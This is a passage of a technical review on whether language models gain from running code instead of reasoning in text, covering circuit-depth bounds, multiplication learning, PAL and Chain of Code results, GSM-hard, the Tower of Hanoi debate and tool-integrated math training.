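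Writing out the running parity removes the problem because each step then depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the next input bit, so its sensitivity does not grow with n. Hahn and Rofin found little fragility even at lengths around 300. Chain of thought can therefore help with a task that needs no extra depth, as it did with modular addition in Li and colleagues' experiments.

Sensitivity only partly explains learning, however. The proof covers encoders, not decoders, and it applies to functions with a single output and to very long inputs. Sensitivity also wrongly predicts that addition is easy. Checking a proposed binary sum has very low average sensitivity because almost every random proposal is wrong and stays wrong after any one bit flips, but this does not help a model that has to produce the sum.

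### Multiplication without written steps

According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), the sensitivity of multiplication also grows in proportion to the input length, although multiplication is in TC0. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined what goes wrong when a small transformer learns to multiply two four-digit numbers.

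Take 4,321 × 8,765 = 37,873,565. The fourth digit from the right comes from four products, 1×8 + 2×7 + 3×6 + 4×5 = 60, plus a carry of 3 from the digits to its right. The total is 63, so the model writes 3 and carries 6. In general, with digits numbered from the right starting at 0,

ĉₖ = Σᵢ₊ⱼ₌ₖ aᵢbⱼ + ⌊ĉₖ₋₁/10⌋,

and the digit is the remainder of ĉₖ after division by 10. The rightmost digit depends on one product, but the fourth depends on ten, including those that affect only the carry.

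A standard transformer trained on questions and answers got less than 1% of the products right. It soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but never the four in between. A 12-layer model did no better. Bai and colleagues conclude that scale does not help, but they also cite earlier work in which a two-billion-parameter model reached 95%, so models that large can evidently learn most of the task.

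Another training method brought a model with only two layers and four attention heads to 100% accuracy. Training began with examples that included the full written working, then removed a few tokens from the start of the working in each round until only the question and answer remained. The finished model's first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at different positions in the text, and its second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. Two layers are therefore enough for this problem, and the standard model failed because its training did not find the method.

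Bai and colleagues then tested a simpler remedy. They trained a model on questions and answers without written steps, but also required it to predict the running total ĉₖ at each digit, which is 63 in the example. The model learned the task almost perfectly. The remedy relies on knowing how multiplication works, and the researchers present it as specific to this task.

### Reasoning from a failure to its cause

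A model's failure without written steps is weak evidence that a task is outside TC0. In the experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, 9 of the 11 tasks that small transformers failed at the training length are in TC0, as are 13 of the 15 that the pretrained models failed. It is more reliable to infer failure from a task being outside TC0, because any fixed model must fail on such a task at some length. For tasks in TC0, the bound doesn't predict whether a model will fail.

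Models learned to multiply and to find links after more informative training, with no extra layers or written steps. If code now has an advantage on such tasks, later models might close much of that gap by learning better methods. Where a bound does apply, it also limits what better training can achieve. For composing permutations in A5, better training could raise the length at which a fixed-depth model fails, but if TC0 ≠ NC1, the model would still fail at some length.

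## Does the gain come from writing a program or from executing it?

When a model uses code, it writes its plan in a formal language instead of in sentences, and an interpreter carries the plan out. Several research groups have separated the effects of these two changes by having a model write a program and then varying what runs it. They found that models did little better when they had to work through the program themselves than when they had no plan at all, and that most of the benefit came from executing the program externally. The main experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and current models would score far higher, so the numbers below are useful for comparing conditions but are a poor guide to what models can do today.

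### The same program with and without an interpreter

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested Codex, OpenAI's programming model at the time, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Their prompts paired example questions with short programs that solved them. Codex wrote a similar program for each new question, and Python ran it. In one variant, the examples also included each program's result, so Codex had to state the answer itself immediately after writing the program.

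Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison in *Chain of Code* with another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. They added a condition in which the model went through its program line by line, writing down the variables' values.

| How the model reached its answer on GSM8K | Codex | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.7% | 16% |
| Wrote a program, then stated the result at once | 23.2% | 22% |
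| Wrote a program, then wrote out the variables line by line | – | 45% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 63% |
| Wrote a program, which Python ran | 72.0% | 71% |

Writing the program without running it added only 3.5 points for Codex and 6 for text-davinci-003. A line such as `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` gives the plan but not the amount of money. The model still has to work out every value in the forward passes that produce the answer, much as it does when answering directly. Writing out the variables line by line doubled the accuracy of text-davinci-003, and running the program in Python added another 26 points. Ordinary chain of thought did better than the line-by-line trace, so imitating an interpreter was not the best way for this model to use written steps.

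Using Python instead of chain of thought raised accuracy by only 6 to 8 points, and exact arithmetic may explain less than half of that. Gao and colleagues found a 6.4-point gain on GSM8K, and they cite earlier experiments in which an external calculator improved Codex's results by 2.3 points. The rest of the gain could come from planning in code, although the experiments differed in other ways. The gap shrank to 2.4 points when Codex answered each question 40 times and the most common answer was used. Many of the mistakes in its chains of thought were therefore random enough for voting to remove.

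How the model writes the program matters, even though Python runs every version equally well. When the example programs put the whole solution in one expression, accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 47.8%. Replacing meaningful variable names with single letters lowered it from 71.8% to 59.0%, below chain of thought, and adding comments brought it back to 69.0%. Python ignores comments, so they can only have helped Codex write the right program. A program with one step per line is a kind of chain of thought, in which each line names a quantity that later lines can use.

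### Large numbers

GSM8K mostly uses small numbers, so Gao and colleagues made a harder version, GSM-hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell from 19.7% to 5.0% with direct answers and from 65.6% to 23.3% with chain of thought, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% with Python.

One question describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars: 12 red cars, two fewer green cars than red, three times as many blue cars as green, and some yellow cars. Codex correctly found 23 yellow cars. The harder version has 9,318,738 red cars instead of 12. Codex followed the same plan and got the numbers of green and blue cars right, but when it subtracted the three counts from 75, it wrote −55,828,829 instead of −46,593,607.

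Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of Codex solutions to the same problems with small and large numbers. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, so the arithmetic was usually at fault. But large numbers sometimes changed the reasoning. In a question about three baskets of food with $2 off each, Codex correctly took off $6 in the original version but subtracted 18 × 2 in the version with large numbers.

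The GSM-hard result is difficult to reconcile with any explanation of code's value based on circuit depth. Execution made a difference of 38 points, even though addition, multiplication and division are all in TC0 and asymptotic bounds don't apply at a small, fixed size like seven digits (Prediction C).

Chain of thought did poorly on large numbers because Codex wrote down the result of each calculation but not the working within it. When it had to find 95% of 3,921,772.0722, for example, it wrote 3,730,654.0682 in one step, and the correct result is about 3,725,683.4686. Each calculation in such a chain of thought is itself answered directly, without intermediate steps. Gao and colleagues put larger numbers into the example solutions, which raised accuracy only from 23.3% to 23.8%. But their published example still adds two eight-digit numbers in a single step, so it didn't show Codex how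 to work digit by digit. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a more detailed chain of thought would have done.

GSM-hard also favours programs in two ways. Gao and colleagues produced most of its answers by taking programs that had solved the original questions and changing a number in them. A program that had reached the right original answer through faulty reasoning would carry its mistake into the answer key, though they checked 25 programs and found no such case. Changing the numbers also made some questions nonsensical. The answer to one is a negative number of yellow cars at a rink. A model that reasons in words may be less likely to give such an answer, while Python does the subtraction regardless.

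### One plan, three ways to carry it out

Sprague, Yin and colleagues ran the comparison on four newer models in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024). Each model first wrote a Python program as its plan. It then either answered immediately, worked through the program step by step in text, or passed it to Python to run. The table also shows the results without a program.

| Model and question set | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Program, then direct answer | Program, then chain of thought | Program run by Python |
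|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 12.5% | 56.2% | 10.6% | 45.0% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 20.1% | 86.4% | 19.6% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 39.1% | 96.1% | 42.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, GSM8K | 32.8% | 94.2% | 39.3% | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM-hard | 2.9% | 20.3% | 3.0% | 18.7% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-hard | 4.4% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 32.4% | 57.9% |
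| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM-hard | 12.8% | 47.8% | 15.8% | 49.7% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GSM-hard | 12.3% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 51.5% | 70.4% |

A program helped the models little or not at all unless it was carried out step by step. On GSM-hard, the models scored 18 to 26 points higher when Python ran the program than when they worked through it in text. On GSM8K, Python clearly helped only the weakest model, and three of the four models did slightly better with ordinary chain of thought than with code. GSM8K questions need only a few easy calculations, so an interpreter can improve little, and the model can still make mistakes when it writes the program.

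This experiment did not hold the plan perfectly fixed, because Sprague and colleagues used a different set of example prompts when Python ran the program. Some of the difference may therefore come from better programs.

The table also suggests that harder arithmetic is only part of the difficulty of GSM-hard. Python handles seven-digit numbers as easily as small ones, so if only the arithmetic had become harder, its accuracy should have been the same on both sets, but it fell by 16 to 26 points. The large numbers may have disrupted the models' plans, the answer key may contain mistakes, and the nonsensical questions may have misled some models. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell by 36 to 54 points. If these other problems affected both methods equally, faulty execution accounts for roughly half of that fall.

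### Results by type of task

Li and colleagues also tested text-davinci-003 on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which were chosen because language models did poorly on them. Some of the tasks are close to problems whose complexity class is known. In the table, "program, then direct answer" means that the model gave the result immediately after writing the program, and "program, then trace" means that it wrote out the variables line by line.

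| Task | Class of the general problem | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Program, then direct answer | Program, then trace | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with a few levels of brackets | TC0 | 0% | 48% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Closing a string of open brackets | TC0 | 6% | 50% | 7% | 1% | 99% |
| Sorting words | TC0 | 51% | 50% | 54% | 54% | 100% |
| Counting objects of one kind | TC0 | 30% | 82% | 50% | 57% | 98% |
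| Working out who lies from a chain of accusations | TC0 | 54% | 100% | 50% | 96% | 97% |
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | NC1-complete | 88% | 89% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Tracking objects that people swap | NC1-complete for five or more objects | 25% | 72% | 24% | 71% | 96% |

The complexity classes don't predict where code helps most. Python's advantage over a direct answer was greatest for bracketed arithmetic, which is in TC0, and smallest for Boolean expressions, which are probably outside it. This doesn't refute Prediction A, because that prediction is about how the gap grows with problem size, and these questions are all short. The Boolean task also has only two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time.

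One experiment in *PAL* did vary the problem size, using a task about a row of coloured objects. As the row got longer, Codex's chain of thought became less accurate, while its programs stayed close to 100% accurate. Finding an object in a row and reading off its neighbour's colour takes only constant depth, so this is another case where the gap grows on a problem inside TC0.

Prediction B, that the number of steps and the error rate matter more than the complexity class, fits the results somewhat better. Python's gains over chain of thought were around 50 points for arithmetic, brackets and sorting, compared with 24 for swapped objects and 11 for Boolean expressions, so being outside TC0 clearly brought no extra benefit. But Li and colleagues did not report accuracy by number of steps, so the part of the prediction about steps and error rate remains untested.

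The trace helped a lot on the tasks about swapped objects and lies, where each line of a program changes something that the next line needs. It did not help with arithmetic or sorting, probably because Python can sort a list or evaluate an expression with one built-in command, which leaves no intermediate values for the model to write down.

Li and colleagues also separated tasks where one program works for every question from tasks where each question needs a new one. In the first group, the model can copy the program from the examples in the prompt and change only the input, so the comparison involves almost no program writing. On the five of these tasks that Python can run, Python averaged 100%, chain of thought 61% and the trace 33%. On the six tasks that needed a new program for each question, Python and chain of thought both averaged 84%. The two groups also differ in other ways, but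 in the second, mistakes in writing programs cancelled out the benefit of running them exactly.

### Long procedures and the Tower of Hanoi

Newer models make far fewer mistakes when they carry out a procedure in text, so the advantage of an interpreter now shows up in longer calculations. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 reasoning in text reached its limit only after more than 2,100 steps, while a short Python loop has no comparable limit.

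In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for 15. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models which had to list all the moves solved small versions but failed completely at around ten disks, and that putting the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. They took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning. Critics replied that long lists of moves exceed the permitted length of an answer, and that the same models could easily write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks.

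Each side was right about part of the problem. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, which does not fit in a 256,000-token window. Ten disks take only about 10,000 tokens, so length alone doesn't explain failure there, although a model that also reasons about each move needs many more. A model that can't correct its mistakes needs 99.93% accuracy on each move to list all 1,023 moves correctly half the time. Execution errors could therefore cause the collapse even in a model that understands the algorithm. But the program for this puzzle is in many textbooks, so writing it may show only that the model remembers it.

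Circuit depth explains little here, because each move can be computed without the others. If the moves are numbered from 1 in binary, the number of zeros at the end of a move's number shows which disk moves. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, which ends in two zeros, so the twelfth move is of the third-smallest disk. The pegs can be computed from remainders after division by 3. A constant-depth threshold circuit can therefore compute any single move from its number, and with enough processors all the moves could be computed at once. The puzzle takes long because it has so many moves to output, as Prediction B would lead us to expect of a task where code has a large advantage. Even that advantage depends on where the output goes, because a model that has to copy a million printed moves into its answer still has to write all of them.

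### When the program is wrong

Code helps only if the model can translate the question into a program. In tests by Gao and colleagues, text-davinci-001, an early model that was poor at programming, solved 26.5% of GSM8K questions with chain of thought but only 8.6% with code. Its successor, text-davinci-002, solved 46.9% with chain of thought and 65.8% with code.

Two papers can also get opposite results on the same task. On questions about dates, Codex scored 76.2% with code and 64.8% with chain of thought in *PAL*, while text-davinci-003 scored 59% with code and 84% with chain of thought in *Chain of Code*. Their results on the coloured objects conflict in the same way. The papers used different models and example programs, and either difference could explain the conflict. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether a type of question suits code.

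Using a solver can lower accuracy when models struggle to translate questions into formal logic. Sprague and colleagues had models rewrite everyday statements as logical formulas for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true. On the FOLIO question set, between 17% and 47% of these translations failed to run, and all four models did worse with Z3 than with chain of thought. Sprague and colleagues replaced each failed translation with a random guess among three possible answers, which would be right about a third of the time. This implies that the translations that did run gave the right answer in 62% to 77% of cases. That is better than chain of thought for every model, though the questions the models translated successfully were probably easier.

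If a translation fails to run, a model that sees the error message can try again, but there is no error message when the program runs and answers a different question.

Some steps are also nearly impossible to program, such as deciding whether a sentence is sarcastic. Li and colleagues let the model call a made-up function, such as `is_fruit(object)`, for these steps. Python runs every line it can, and the model supplies the result of any line Python can't run. Over all 23 tasks, this mixture scored 84%, compared with 72% for chain of thought and 48% for Python alone.

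A program can also give the right answer without containing much mathematics. In *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025) sorted the programs of five models by how they reached their answers. They used a classifier that agreed with human judges 81% of the time, so the shares are approximate. On school-level problems, about 20% of GPT-4's programs and 26% of Llama 3.1 8B's tried every possible value. About 16% of the programs by StarCoder2, a small programming model, contained no calculation and just returned a result. On harder competition problems, the GPT models and Qwen2.5 relied on trial and error or remembered results about twice as often.

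How much execution adds depends on the kind of program. If a program only returns a number, the model has already done the work and Python adds nothing. If it uses trial and error, it depends entirely on Python. To find the least common multiple of 84 and 90, a loop can test every number from 90 upwards and stop at 1,260, after 1,171 tests. A model working in text would do better to find the greatest common divisor, 6, and compute 84 × 90 / 6. An interpreter therefore changes which plan is worth writing, and an experiment that makes a model work through a program in text may give it a plan it would never have chosen for itself. This may partly explain why all four models in the comparison by Sprague and colleagues did worse on GSM8K when they worked through a program in text than when they reasoned in their own way.

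## Which kinds of mathematical problem gain most from code?

Code helps most with problems whose answer a short program can search for or calculate directly. In contest mathematics, researchers have found large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and small ones in geometry. Code also helps somewhat with problems that look too abstract to program.

A program can take over a deep step (a long chain of dependent operations), a wide step (many independent checks) or an error-prone step (a short calculation that the model tends to get wrong). Only deep steps run into the transformer's limit on serial depth. None of the studies below sorts its problems by complexity class or measures the depth of the computations models offloaded to Python, so their published examples are the best evidence of which kind of work the code did.

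### Gains by subject

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight mathematics model, to mix written reasoning with Python. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each correct final answer. They then compared the accuracy, by subject, of the original model reasoning in text, the original model prompted to use Python, and the trained model using Python. The tests were AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American school competition, and OlymMATH, 100 olympiad-level problems.

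Python brought substantial gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and training increased them further. The gains in geometry were marginal, and training increased them much less. Bai and colleagues suggest that exact calculation stops errors from building up over a long derivation, whereas success in geometry depends more on setting up the figure correctly.

Each subject has few problems. AIME 2024 averages seven or eight per subject across the four subjects, so a single problem can move a subject's score by more than ten percentage points. The geometry result is more credible than these small samples suggest because it appeared on both sets.

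Subject labels are also a poor guide to the kind of computation a problem requires. *EEFSUVA* (2025), which presents another olympiad benchmark, calls olympiad combinatorics "intentionally non-algorithmic", yet combinatorics is one of the subjects where Python helped a lot. Both can be true if the intended solution is a clever construction but the answer is a count that a program can find by listing every case.

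One example in Bai and colleagues' paper asks for the largest real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z, where z is complex and |z| = 4. The trained model substituted z = 4(cos θ + i sin θ), reduced the real part to 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, and used the fact that the maximum of a cos θ + b sin θ is √(a² + b²). It called Python only after this, to compute √(324² + 432²) = 540. This calculation is neither deep nor wide, and it is easy by hand because 324, 432 and 540 are 108 times 3, 4 and 5. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failing on the same problem. It wrote code but left out the print statement, so Python returned nothing, and the model answered 108√31.

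Bai and colleagues also report that code helps more on harder benchmarks, but in their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, this depends on how the gain is measured. Python added 3.8 percentage points on MATH500, a set of easier competition problems, 17.7 on AIME 2024 and 15.0 on OlymMATH. The model already solved 75% of MATH500 without Python, compared with 8% of AIME 2024 and 3% of OlymMATH, so it had less room to improve on MATH500. As a share of the problems it got wrong without Python, the net gain was similar on all three sets, at 15% on MATH500, 19% on AIME 2024 and 16% on OlymMATH.

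### Gains by how easy a problem is to program

Lin and Xu, whose theorems about tools came up earlier, also trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, to use Python by reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems. They tested it on both AIME sets and on the 512 hardest olympiad problems in Omni-MATH whose answers a simple program can check. The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

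| Benchmark | Text, 1 attempt | Python, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On the Omni-MATH problems, the model with Python solved 79 (15.4%) that the text model never solved in 256 attempts, and missed 9 (1.8%) that the text model did solve.

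On the Omni-MATH problems, allowing 256 attempts narrowed the gap between the text model and the model with Python only from 15.4 points to 13.7, and eight attempts with Python solved as many problems as 256 without it. If Python only prevented occasional slips, the text model should have nearly caught up over that many attempts. It therefore had very little chance of solving most of the 79 problems in any single attempt. The necessary calculation may have been too long to write out, or so long that a mistake was almost certain, or the model may not have found a workable approach. Both a long chain and a large search would have this effect, so the result doesn't distinguish deep steps from wide ones.

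Lin and Xu limited each response to 16,384 tokens, which is low by 2026 standards and made the text model's task harder. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) allows 80,000 tokens, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allows 131,000 on AIME and 256,000 on a set of harder olympiad questions. With a limit that high, the text model might have solved some of the 79 problems too.

The two models also seem to have had different training. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version of Qwen3-8B with the same reinforcement learning as the tool model, but in the comparison over 256 attempts they describe only the tool model as trained this way and call the baseline "Qwen3 8B". If the baseline had no extra training, some of the gap in single attempts comes from training rather than Python. Over 256 attempts, the mismatch may matter less or even favour the text model, since Lin and Xu cite earlier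 work in which reinforcement learning raised accuracy on single attempts but left models solving fewer problems over many attempts.

Experiments with smaller models show how much comparing a model before and after training can exaggerate the benefit of code. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use Python, with reinforcement learning as the last stage, and raised its average score on five benchmarks from 48.1% to 58.3%. But a text-only model of the same size that had also gone through reinforcement learning scored 56.3%. The two models had different training data, so the two-point gap is only a rough estimate of what Python added.

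To find out which problems benefited, Lin and Xu had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each of the 512 for "algorithmic friendliness", using the problem and the idea behind its solution:

- 5: a textbook algorithm solves the problem directly.
- 4: an algorithm works after a standard formula or simple transformation.
- 3: an algorithm works after a significant mathematical insight.
- 2: an algorithm is impractical.
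- 1: computation cannot solve the problem, for example because it calls for a formal proof.

As expected, Python's advantage was largest on problems scoring 4 to 5. But even on problems scoring 1 to 2.5, the model with Python solved about 9 percentage points more of them in 256 attempts. Lin and Xu conclude that code also helps with problems that depend on abstract insight.

That conclusion depends on the choice of problems. All 512 have answers that a program can check, so a model can solve even the most abstract ones by finding the right value without proving anything. The score also doesn't measure depth, so a search through a million independent cases and a recurrence with a million dependent steps could both get a 5.

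### What the programs computed

Lin and Xu qualitatively examined their model's solutions and identified three uses of Python: running an algorithm, exploring conjectures and doing tedious calculations.

Their example of running an algorithm concerns a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b differ, that fits in a circle of radius a + b. The question is how many pairs (m, n) make this possible if neither number exceeds 100. The model set x = a/(a + b) and derived the condition

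m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.

It then wrote a program that checked all 10,000 pairs for a solution and counted 940. The checks are independent and each needs only a few values of the arcsine, so this step is wide but shallow. Writing out the checks would take 200,000 tokens even at 20 tokens per pair, about 12 times the limit.

The problem can be solved without a search, but with Python the model didn't have to notice this. As x goes from 0 to 1, the left side of the equation goes from nπ/6 to mπ/6, so it must pass through π if one of m and n is below 6 and the other is above 6. There are 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 such pairs, and they account for the whole count.

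The problem in the example of exploration is to find the largest λ such that, for any positive p, q, r and s, at least one root a + bi of two related cubic equations satisfies |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model got the candidate λ = √3 from the case where p, q, r and s are all 1. It then used Python to find the roots of a few other cubics, whose non-real roots all had larger values of |b|/|a|. This step was laborious to do in text, but it was not deep, because constant-depth threshold circuits can approximate the roots of a cubic, as an earlier section explained. Nor was it wide, because the model tried only a few cubics.

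Lin and Xu say the model went on to construct a rigorous proof, but the proof they print is wrong. Its claim that every non-real root of a cubic of this kind has |b|/|a| of at least √3 fails for z³ + 2.9z² + 2.9z + 1 = 0, whose non-real roots have a ratio of about 0.33. The faulty proof doesn't affect the score, because the benchmark checks only the final value. This scoring method probably helps explain the 9-point gain on the least algorithmic problems, since a few numerical experiments can support a guess that a mathematician would have to prove.

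Lin and Xu illustrate tedious calculation with a geometry problem about a triangle with a given circumcentre and midpoint. The model placed the triangle in a coordinate system, found one corner at (75√13/7, 450/7), and left the remaining vector calculations to Python. These calculations apply a short, fixed sequence of operations to awkward numbers, so they are error-prone but not deep. The example also shows that code can help with geometry once the model has set up the problem correctly.

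None of the three examples contains a long chain of dependent steps. Lin and Xu mention dynamic programming among the algorithms their model ran, but none of their examples uses it. Dynamic programming could involve such a chain, because it fills in a table in which later entries depend on earlier ones.

The Python libraries that models call are another clue. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) lists those its models used most often on AIME, including gmpy2 for arithmetic with large numbers, sympy for algebra, networkx for graphs and pulp for linear programming. Arithmetic is in TC0, while graph reachability and linear programming are probably outside it. But we can't tell from a library's name how large the problem was, and contest problems usually involve only small graphs and systems.

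Models also use Python to check results they already have. Li and colleagues trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model to use code and had another model classify their programs by purpose. One version used 68% of its code for checking (82% by another figure in the same paper), and the other used 49%. When a model has already worked out a result in text, the computation was evidently not too deep for its chain of thought, so checking it with code helps by catching errors.

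### Habits that make code useful

Stronger models check and revise their work more often when they use an interpreter. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models on SymBench, a set of symbolic reasoning tasks. Qwen3-8B, which did best, checked intermediate results, divided the problem into parts and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its responses. It abandoned a failed approach and tried another in 44%, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

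These habits could be a sign of a capable model rather than the reason for its success, so Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also added them to the training examples. After reinforcement learning with Python, the average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 changed as follows.

| Model | Standard training | With the habits added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.7% | 49.5% |
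| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 65.6% |

The best of the three models got worse. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suspect that the new examples made it write less and use fewer words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "check". The habits seem to help models that lack them, but they do not reliably improve performance.

They also made Qwen3-8B reason longer before writing its program by inserting the word "let" each time it was about to stop reasoning. Doing this twice raised accuracy from 20.0% to 23.2% on optimisation tasks and from 28.9% to 30.1% on mathematics, but lowered it from 58.4% to 57.0% on search tasks. Because the model had an interpreter in every case, these scores show where more planning helps but don't show which tasks gain most from code.

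Using code more often or earlier doesn't necessarily help. When Lin and Xu changed their training to reward early use, the first program on AIME 2025 appeared about 1,000 tokens into the response instead of about 4,000. The average number of programs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed the same.

Li and colleagues found that models often wasted effort by working through a tedious calculation in text before writing code for it, then recalculating Python's result by hand instead of relying on it. To correct this, they inserted hints into 30 worked solutions at the points where the model did either of these things. Training that began with these examples produced the version that used only 49% of its code for checking. This version used 40 to 50% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 than the other version but was no more accurate, averaging 81.3% on five benchmarks compared with 81.8%.

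Whether code runs is a weak sign of whether the answer is right. In 960 responses to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, Bai and colleagues found that 39% of the correct responses contained at least one program that failed to run, while 36% of the incorrect ones contained only programs that ran. They attribute the errors in that 36% to working but misguided code, but their figures don't rule out mistakes in the written reasoning.

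### Has the gap narrowed in stronger models?

AIME can no longer measure how much Python adds to the best models. OpenAI reported that o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, scored 98.7% on AIME 2024 and 99.5% on AIME 2025 with tools. Vals AI's *AIME* page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 98.1% in April 2026, and the company has since stopped testing new models on AIME because scores are so close to the maximum. At these scores, a model with tools could lead one without them by at most a point or two.

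Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* argues that AIME should not have a Python setting, because contestants are meant to work by hand. A problem that is hard only because nobody can check thousands of cases on paper becomes easy with a loop. That is a good reason to keep Python out of a test of mathematical skill, but it also makes such problems useful for studying what code adds.

Harder benchmarks don't isolate the effect of Python either. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, Epoch AI requires models to submit each answer as a Python function, so code is always part of the test. For the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models in a new agent system with the same models in their developers' coding agents. GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0 in the new system. But the systems also differ in how they retrieve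 information, how long they run and whether several agents work together, so the gain is weak evidence of Python's effect.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested recent models with and without Python on GSM8K, the school-level word problems used in *PAL*. For each model, they counted a question as simple if the model got it right in at least half of eight text-only attempts, and as complex otherwise. When Python was available, each model decided whether to use it.

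| Model | Simple, text | Simple, Python available | Complex, text | Complex, Python available | Python calls per complex question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 11.2% | 17.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 11.9% | 62.9% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 23.4% | 68.5% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% | 94.2% | 9.0% | 20.1% | 1.26 |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.2% | 90.2% | 26.1% | 54.5% | 0.10 |

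Zeng and colleagues conclude that tools are crucial for complex problems and slightly harmful for simple ones. However, they used text-only accuracy both to sort the questions and as the baseline. Questions on which a model was unlucky in its text-only attempts are more likely to be in the complex group, and a second set of text-only attempts would probably do better on them. The reverse applies to the simple group. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if Python had no effect.

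GLM-4.6 averaged only 0.10 Python calls per complex question, so it used Python on at most 10% of them, yet its accuracy rose by 28 points. At least 18 of those points must have another cause, such as a different prompt or chance. By the same reasoning, so must at least 12 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 45 points. This is another reason we can't tell from these results how much running code adds for current models.

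Comparisons of older open-weight models give some idea of whether longer chains of thought have reduced the benefit of code. Two of the three models in the table are long-reasoning models, and the third, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, is not. The last column shows the net gain as a share of the problems the text version got wrong.

| Model | AIME 2024, text | AIME 2024, Python | Gain in points | Gain as a share of errors |
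|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 8.1% | 25.8% | 17.7 | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B (Lin and Xu) | 63.3% | 78.3% | 15.0 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (Li and colleagues) | 72.9% | 77.3% | 4.4 | 16% |

In percentage points, the gap is much smaller for the strongest of these models. As a share of errors, it is about the same for the strongest and the weakest, so the gap may narrow because the stronger model leaves fewer errors to fix. Qwen3-8B had the largest gain as a share of errors, probably helped by its tight token limit and the extra training of its Python version. The models also differ in size, so the table can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

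However, long chains of thought can make up for the lack of an interpreter. Bai and colleagues compared their trained model, which uses Python, with a text-only model of similar size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlymMATH. The text-only model averaged 44.7% accuracy against 34.4% for the model with Python, but it wrote about 13,800 tokens per problem, eight times as many.
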